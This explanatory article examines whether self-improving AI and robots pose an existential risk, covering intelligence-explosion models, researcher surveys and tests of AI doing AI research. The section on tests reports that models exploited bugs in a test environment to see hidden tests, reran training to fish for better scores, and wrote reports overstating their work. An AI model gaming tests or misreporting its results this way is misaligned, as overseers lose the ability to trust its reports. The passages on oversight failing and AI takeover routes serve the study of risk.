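# Do robots and self-improving AI pose an existential risk?

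## What is the argument that self-improving robots could end humanity?

The argument that self-improving robots could end humanity combines two claims. The first is that AI systems may take over the work of improving AI and become more capable than the people who supervise them. The second is that robots may take over building robots and running the industries that people depend on. If both happened, and the resulting systems worked against people, people might have no way to recover. Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument, and some of the disagreement is about what its terms mean.

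An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second category includes futures in which people survive but never again decide anything important. Writers disagree about which outcomes count as existential. In *AI Survival Stories* (*Philosophy of AI*), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, with a drastically smaller population over thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people much freedom in private life. They count the first three as existential, but not loss of control alone. On the broader definition, loss of control would also count if it permanently closed off most of what humanity might have become.

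Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a vehicle, a drone or a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person). Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe it as the overlap between classical robots, many of which lack autonomy and reasoning, and software agents, most of which lack a body. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device to set recent work apart from ordinary robotics.

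Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. An AI could meet either definition without having a robot body.

Self-improvement means AI doing the research or engineering that produces more capable AI. For a robot, it also means learning from its own experience. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the recursive form, in which an AI system creates a better AI system, which in turn creates a better one. Conitzer writes that this idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but is now plausible because current systems can program, do mathematics and work coherently for long periods. A robot that builds another robot is manufacturing rather than self-improving, since a fleet could double in size without any machine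 in it becoming more intelligent.

Misalignment, finally, is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

### The argument in six steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI improves quickly. AI systems do more and more of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and capabilities outrun the people and institutions meant to supervise them.
2. AI gains physical reach through robots, vehicles, drones and automated factories, or through people who carry out its instructions.
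3. The machines multiply. Robots build more robots, and the factories that make them.
4. The machines can do without people. They generate power, make chips, mine materials and repair one another with no human labour.
5. People fail to stop them. They notice too late, cannot agree on what to do, or no longer have a switch that works.
6. The goals of the AI, or of the people who direct it, lead to catastrophe.

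In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of such research. The statement concerns research done on computers and does not mention robots. Automating research also doesn't guarantee explosive improvement, because whether the gains compound depends on how quickly further gains get harder to find.

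Extinction and permanent disempowerment depend on different steps in the list, but both require a push toward catastrophe and a failure to stop it (steps 5 and 6). Fast improvement makes both more likely, mainly because it shortens the time people have to react, but neither strictly requires it. Cappelen and colleagues describe a route that doesn't require superintelligence, which they call "supernumerosity". Millions of AIs with human-level ability control large parts of the economy and the weapons systems, and competition with people ends in destruction.

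Physical reach matters more for extinction than for disempowerment, because extinction requires some means of killing people everywhere they live. Robots could be that means, but so could an engineered disease, which would not require a growing robot population. An AI could disempower people by holding power through software, money and institutions while people went on doing the physical work.

Self-sufficiency, step 4, separates the two outcomes most sharply. An AI that killed everyone while people still ran its power stations would soon shut down, so an AI with longer-term goals has a reason to wait until machines can replace the workers. Extinction does not logically require self-sufficiency, because an AI indifferent to its own survival, or a human group bent on mass murder, would have no such reason to wait. But machines could not replace humanity without it, whereas a regime that only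 wanted obedience could keep people at work indefinitely.

### An AI's goals and its owner's goals

Step 6 covers two dangers that call for different remedies. In one, a misaligned AI pursues a goal that nobody chose for it. Such an AI could be dangerous without being hostile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that human beings "consist of useful resources (such as conveniently located atoms)" and depend on many more. It also quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who thought an AI indifferent to people was more likely than a hostile one to wipe them out, in pursuit of some other goal.

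The other danger is that robots obey someone who wants power. Perlo and colleagues describe how this could happen. Robots would make their owners richer, employers would depend less on workers and so respond less to their needs, and consumers would come to depend on the owners for goods and services. They think the resulting concentration of power might eventually make a coup with robots easier. Rulers have so far needed soldiers and workers, who can desert or strike, and obedient robots would remove some of that check.

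Training AI to follow instructions reduces the danger from misaligned goals, but it does nothing to stop a would-be dictator and may even help one, since a perfectly obedient robot also obeys a usurper. Dictatorships have fallen before, so a coup would count as an existential catastrophe only if machines made the resulting dictatorship permanent.

### From robot bodies to software

People feared that machines would replace them long before computers existed. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He described machines as a kind of evolving life bred by people, expected them to eventually become our masters, and called for war on them before that happened.

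Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". Its robots are factory-made workers of artificial flesh. They revolt and kill everyone except one builder, then discover that they cannot complete step 4, making more of themselves, because the only instructions have burned.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a version of the story that didn't require machines to have bodies. He pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. The writer Vernor Vinge developed the idea in a 1993 essay on the coming "technological singularity".

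Robots still remained prominent for decades. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) that intelligent machines would succeed humanity. He regarded these machines with some affection, as humanity's descendants. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by Moravec's writing. In his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy warned that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might copy themselves, a danger that nuclear weapons do not pose.

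Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) focuses on software. In Bostrom's account, the decisive event is a leap in intelligence, after which the winning system finds physical means, of which robots are only one. Good had also focused on software half a century earlier, but the idea reached the wider public at about this time. Scientific American's 2015 article *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* shows the change under way. Its headline mentions robots, but in the article the physicist Max Tegmark explains the worry about an AI that improves its own software over and over, perhaps every minute.

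In the same year, Prokopenko and Budden objected to the robot version of the argument in *Is humanity just a phase in a robotic evolution?*, written for the World Economic Forum. They argued that an advanced robot species would need a cycle of self-improvement in hardware as well as in software. As evidence they used RoboCup, a robot football competition with leagues for physical robots and leagues for simulated players. Teams in the simulation leagues, which do not have to deal with overheating motors or broken parts, made faster progress on collective play. Yet physical robots seldom adopted the behaviours these teams developed, and the rate of adoption had arguably slowed. This was partly because real robots are expensive to buy, maintain and transport. Prokopenko and Budden thought the more basic reason was that the laws of nature constrain hardware in ways that largely do not apply to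 a growing computer network.

Prokopenko and Budden concluded that robots would go on lagging behind software, and called this reassuring. Their argument has force against steps 2 and 3 because a program can copy itself in seconds and a gearbox cannot. They also held that nobody could move a mind from a network into a robot without destroying what made it a mind. That claim has held up poorly, since developers now routinely run large AI models on robots. Still, Perlo and colleagues described a similar lag in 2025, with robot models improving markedly while hardware good enough to use them was slow to arrive.

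This reassurance is limited, though. Prokopenko and Budden granted that software might improve at a rapid or even exponential rate, which is most of what step 1 requires, and they warned against letting any virtual system become a single point of failure for the physical world. If robots lag behind software, that delays the risk of extinction by robots but offers little protection against an AI that acts through people.

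### Four ways humanity could survive

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" here means having the capabilities required to threaten human survival. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen, which they call "survival stories". The stories relate to the six steps as follows.

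| Survival story | What saves humanity | Where the six-step argument breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard | Step 1, or the physical steps 2 to 4 |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Step 1, by human choice |
| Alignment | The AI's goals give it no reason to destroy humanity | Step 6, for the AI's own goals |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Step 5 |

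Robots are hardest to fit into the technical plateau. An extremely intelligent AI whose robots could not mend a power line might still lack the power to threaten humanity's survival, in which case the plateau would be in robotics. But Cappelen and colleagues require a barrier that rules out destruction by terrorists misusing AI as well as by a rogue system. Clumsy robots would be a sufficient barrier only if every other weapon were unavailable too.

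Cappelen and colleagues argue against a technical plateau by citing recursive self-improvement, the supernumerosity route, and the regular gains that developers have had from spending more on computing power. Sceptics answer that larger language models will not learn to plan, or that human-written training data will run out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles matter for the next few decades, whereas their question covers a few thousand years. The same reply weakens the argument from slow hardware, because a fifty-year lag is small over millennia, though it is a long time for people to prepare.

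A ban faces a collective action problem because each developer stands to gain from going ahead, while everyone shares the risk and one developer's restraint does not stop its rivals. Accidents might change minds, as the Hindenburg disaster did for airships, but air pollution kills about seven million people a year and has not led to a general ban on the machines that cause it.

Proponents of this argument set a low bar for alignment. An AI absorbed in obscure mathematics would qualify, so long as it left people alone. They doubt that such indifference would last, because most goals use scarce resources and even an indifferent system may resist human attempts to control it. Companies also have no use for an AI that ignores them, so they would build one that did not.

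Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist, but according to this argument, all human safety tools depend on critical steps that can fail. AI could help make AI safer, but danger and safety will probably advance at uneven rates, leaving periods when danger is ahead. Success also creates risk, because researchers with a safe system will be tempted to build a more powerful one.

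To estimate the chance of doom, Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Catastrophe requires a hole in every slice. If *p*₁ is the chance that the first layer holds, *p*₂ the chance that the second holds given that the first has failed, and so on, then

P(doom) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄).

If each of the four layers has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is one in sixteen, or about 6%. To get below 1% with four equal layers, each must hold about 68% of the time after the earlier ones have failed. The argument is that an optimist who sees no significant risk therefore has to be unreasonably confident. The condition that earlier layers have failed matters because oversight is hardest when AI has become extremely powerful and badly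 misaligned.

The authors acknowledge that their framing shifts the burden of proof onto the sceptic, who must explain how humanity survives. A sceptic about robots can fairly object that the two premises leave out the physical steps, since the words "extremely powerful" cover factories, mines and repair crews without mentioning them. Treating these as further layers would lower the estimate, but by less than simple multiplication suggests, because an AI good enough to automate research might also be good at designing robots and evading oversight. Much of the dispute depends on that connection between intellectual and physical ability.

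### What AI researchers estimate

The usual benchmark for the probability of extinction is still a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports that 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. The main extinction question was how likely progress in AI was to one day cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) restates the results for the 1,321 people who answered that version. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, a very deep disagreement that the median doesn't show.

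The question does not mention robots or specify a deadline or a mechanism, and it combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who feared a dictatorship run by software and one who feared a robot army could therefore both answer 5%. Other questions in the survey did involve physical work. For instance, one asked when unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of that by 2047. These answers do not show how much of the 5% depends on robots.

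Questions worded differently gave similar results. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, researchers answered four questions about outcomes like extinction, and the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. In the preprint of the study, Grace and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

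Some researchers reject the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take it. He declined after reading the questions, objecting that many were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk. About one in seven of the invited researchers took part. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a check can easily miss a difference in opinion between people who answer and people who, like Dietterich, refuse.

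The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the main worry. The two surveys are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

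A newer poll points to growing unease about the pace of development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, since someone could hold that view whether they put the chance at 2% or 50%.

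Individual researchers have given far higher figures than the median. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different time periods and conditions.

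Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. When the models were asked to choose the most likely of four causes, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI and almost none were malicious use. Kauk thinks these answers probably echo published polls and other human writing, so the models' agreement adds little independent evidence.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) gave 70%. Such an event could fall far short of extinction. The forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

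## How fast could AI improve itself?

Step 1 of the argument, in which AI becomes more capable than the people meant to supervise it, rests on I. J. Good's idea of machines that design ever better machines. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

An explosion follows only with a further assumption about how large the improvements are and how long each one takes. Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but each gain is half the size of the one before. Improvement never stops, but the total gain always stays below twice the first. Or suppose the gains stay the same size but each takes twice as long as the last. If the first took a month, the tenth would take more than 40 years. Most later work on the intelligence explosion tries to estimate these two quantities.

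Later versions of the argument also require less capable AI. Good's machine surpasses everyone at everything, but AI could begin to speed up its own development once it can do the work of AI researchers, even if it remains poor at other jobs.

### Three feedback loops

Better AI could help build still better AI by improving software or chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the chip route in two, which gives three feedback loops with very different delays.

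In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques used to build AI. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. Post-training, which refines a model after its main training run, can bring improvements much sooner.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). The same number of factories can then produce more computing power. Factories need months to adopt a new technology, and longer to produce enough new chips to matter. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year.

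In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories, and also mine and transport the materials. A new factory takes years to build. Only this loop needs advanced robots, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take it over last, partly because robotics has progressed slowly.

They measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, effective compute doubles.

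| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research and engineering | Months, to train a model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Many months, to adopt designs and print chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
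| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years, to build factories | About 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, while discoveries may not increase in proportion to the number of researchers. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the software and chip technology loops running together, and at about 90% with all three.

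Progress could therefore start slowly and still become very fast. In one of their scenarios, the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, and progress continues at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until growing chip production gradually makes it extremely fast. In another, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until the hardware loops catch up. In the third and fastest, software first improves a millionfold or more within months, which produces technology good enough to shorten the delays in the chip industry. The lag of robots behind software, which Prokopenko and Budden found reassuring, would slow the chip production loop, but the software loop could proceed without robots.

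The routes also differ in who would hold power. An explosion in software alone would favour whoever already owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single American company. An explosion that needed factories, mines and power plants would involve many countries, which would make a takeover by one owner harder.

Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as a transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff that fast is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training takes months. In the takeoff model they consulted, the transition takes months even under aggressive assumptions.

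### When each improvement comes faster than the last

Economists who study research and growth use a simple equation that also describes the software loop. Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. The growth rate of *A* (its percentage growth per month, say) is then

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better and the easy ideas run out.

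While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so the model assumes that *R* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so each improvement raises it if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. The usual summary is the ratio *r* = λ/β, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, and progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 1.

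This example assumes that λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If *r* = 1.25, β is 0.8 and the factor is 0.87. If *r* = 0.8, β is 1.25 and the factor is 1.19.

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
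| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings multiply effective compute by about a thousand, which Davidson and colleagues equate with a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At *r* = 1.25, the first such jump takes almost three years, the second less than nine months and the third a little over two months. The remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, would all be complete by about 46 months after the start.

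No real process doubles infinitely many times, and the equation leaves out the time it takes to train a model. In this example, the sixth doubling takes three months, as long as a training run. To stay on schedule after that, AI would have to get most of its gains from post-training or make training much shorter.

An *r* below 1 does not rule out a dangerous burst either. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of fast AI researchers could speed up progress immediately, before any compounding. If the first doubling took two weeks instead of six months, even *r* = 0.8 would give a thousandfold improvement in about a year. Progress would slow throughout that year, but it would start so fast that supervisors might not notice the slowdown.

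### How well anyone knows *r*

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI, which found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input, depending on the area of software. They also cite Davidson and Houlden (2025), who adjusted for progress other than efficiency and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

That range covers very different futures. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 6 months, the second doubling would take 17 months and the third four years if *r* = 0.4. If *r* = 3.6, every possible doubling would happen within about 15 months. The central estimate of 1.2 is so close to the threshold that a modest error would reverse the conclusion, so the odds for the software loop are about even.

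These figures all come from a period when people did the research, and computing power grew alongside the number of researchers. If larger experiments produced some of the gains, crediting them all to the researchers makes the estimate of *r* too high. *r* may also fall as software approaches its limits, since we can learn little from the past about ideas that nobody has reached yet.

The assumption that research effort grows as fast as software improves is also doubtful. An algorithm that makes training twice as efficient doesn't necessarily let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But a better AI model may contribute more than two copies of a worse one, in which case the assumption understates the feedback.

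### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He says defenders of the claim, such as David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, assume sustained, accelerating growth without showing that it would happen. Such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs strong evidence, and Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the opposite.

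One is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But the model already includes this growing difficulty, as β. An 18-fold rise in effort is about four doublings, and chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the same decades, so *r* for chips was about 5. Davidson and colleagues get the same figure from historical data on the computing power that a dollar buys. They expect a lower value in future, because AI would add thinking but not laboratories and because chips are approaching physical limits. Bloom's evidence therefore shows that steady progress in chips required ever more researchers, but not that progress would slow if the number of researchers grew along with the chips.

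Thorstad also cites physical limits. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms, and factories and electricity cost money. One reply is that such limits would eventually end an explosion but might not prevent one, depending on how far away they are. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the first AI to match top human experts may need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn. They guess that software could then improve until it is ten million times as efficient as the human brain. Human learning provides a biological example for the first part of that estimate, but the second part has no comparable support.

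Thorstad also points out that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the inputs used to produce it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Part of this comes from the choice of scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic by design and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. But the optimists' own figures also support the objection. The trillionfold improvement in software that Davidson and colleagues think possible amounts to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Four such jumps beyond the best human researchers might still be a large gain in ability, though nobody has a good way to predict their effects.

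The objections are strongest against the ambitious claim that Thorstad set out to refute. Step 1 depends on a much weaker claim, because AI could outpace its supervisors by being somewhat more capable than they are, much faster and extremely numerous.

### Would computing power hold research back?

Thorstad's remaining worry, that progress depends on its slowest part, is now the main point of technical dispute about the software loop. AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, former Epoch AI researchers who founded the company Mechanize, are prominent defenders of this view.

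In the model, a limit on experiments can prevent an explosion. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the amount of thinking raises research effort by only 41%, and the effective value of *r* halves. An *r* of 1.25 becomes about 0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion. If experiments and thinking are useful only in fixed proportions, extra thinking soon adds nothing.

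Others reply that when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments, catch errors earlier and learn more from small models. Erdil's side can answer that some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so the experiments that matter must grow along with the best models.

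In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether researchers can substitute for computing power. In one version of their analysis, they readily could. In another, which measured computing power relative to the size of the leading models, adding more of either was nearly useless without more of the other. Ten years of data from four companies are too little to tell which version is right.

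Limited human attention can also slow research. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that AI coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software their companies shipped. If AI finished nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. That limit would disappear once AI could do the last tenth too, so a long period of modest speed-ups could end abruptly.

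### Tests of AI on AI research

AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and automation has indeed started with engineering. In 2022, leading models could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds. That rose to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, according to *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026).

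The figures come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its measurements have since become harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, for instance to reveal information about hidden tests. According to R&D World, the estimate was 71 hours when cheating attempts were discarded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of its figures for Sol robust, but it concluded that the model did not enable fully automated AI research.

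METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial of how much newer models help people. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a big gain for models released only months apart. However, the task had a clear numerical target, and AI agents do best on such tasks because they can try one change after another and keep whatever raises the score.

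Research often has no such target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

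They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines. This surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, then dropped them after small, poorly designed tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but didn't change the underlying design.

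Both agents also finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so more computing power would not have made them succeed. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers to compare it with. More fundamentally, Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading AI companies requires open-ended research. If most of it comes from gradually improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they never write a good paper.

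In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The test combines an open-ended search with a numerical result. Each AI had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

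On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye credit it with 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models also wrote reports that overstated how original and useful their methods were.

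The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data, but they still fell short of it. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several bad results. AI therefore still struggles both to come up with good ideas and to carry them out. The misleading reports also slow research, because people have to check all of the AI's work.

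A benchmark released in November supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models, given 12 hours and powerful chips, fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges.

These tests are evidence against the claim that AI can already run the software loop by itself. They are weak evidence about next year, partly because Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Kirgis and colleagues also found that AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human experts considered most serious. This is another reason for caution, because if AI can judge research reliably, developers could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers could tell good research from bad or would have rejected any paper.

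### What the companies report

AI companies know more about their own research than outsiders do, but they also have products to sell. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out post-training on a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that Luna's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this. Anthropic said in June that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not happened yet. But it also said, according to The Decoder, that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about the direction of Claude's work.

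Google DeepMind has given two accounts that seem to conflict. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some components of the work, but people were still involved.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI helped design, tune and debug the models, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

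Both accounts can be true. AI may do much of the work behind each new model while the overall rate of progress stays the same, if further gains are getting harder to find about as fast as AI adds to the research effort. In the model, growing research effort would then offset the effect of β. Four releases in five weeks don't show acceleration either, because a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. The October finding deserves more weight than the November remark because it comes from a formal safety report rather than an interview, although it describes an earlier period.

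Outsiders could check such claims more easily if companies reported the same things. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings would show whether fewer tasks still need people.

### Forecasts

Leaders of AI companies expect to automate their own research soon. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Ege Erdil expects it to take longer because he thinks limited computing power will hold research back. When this happens depends largely on what counts as an automated researcher, since an AI that can only improve well-defined scores could arrive long before one that can choose which questions to work on.

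Google DeepMind sets one threshold for AI that automates machine-learning research and another for AI that greatly accelerates it. Its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a roughly 30% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one of them by late 2027.

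## What can robots do now, and can they improve themselves?

As of late 2026, robots can fold laundry, make espresso and outrun any person, but they still fail often at ordinary tasks, especially when objects are unfamiliar or have to fit together precisely. Robots also learn from their own attempts, although people choose the tasks, label many of the results and repair the machines. These abilities matter for step 2 of the argument, in which AI gains physical reach, because an AI has to rely on people for most physical work until machines can do it well.

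### From an instruction to a movement

Most advanced robots have several layers of control that work at different speeds. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the company Physical Intelligence. When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, a model that handles both images and language breaks the job into short instructions, such as "open the fridge door". These instructions leave out details like where to grip the handle, so another model generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. It makes new pictures whenever the instruction changes, and otherwise every four seconds.

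The instruction and pictures go to a robot foundation model, a large neural network trained on images, text and robot data that can perform many tasks or control many kinds of robot bodies. The model combines these inputs with camera images and the robot's joint positions to produce a batch of 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a batch covers one second. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer batch, which lets it correct its movements two or three times a second.

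A much simpler controller then drives each motor. It compares the joint's actual angle with the commanded one and applies a turning force:

force = *a* × (commanded angle − actual angle) − *b* × (speed of the joint).

The first term pulls the joint toward its target, and the second slows the joint so it doesn't overshoot. Engineers choose the constants *a* and *b* to suit the robot.

Physical Intelligence's robots have wheels or fixed bases, so they don't need to balance, but walking humanoids do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that these humanoids mostly balance using a method more than fifty years old. Sensors in the feet measure how the ground pushes back, and powerful motors move the body whenever it starts to tip. Companies seem to have added some machine learning to reduce falls.

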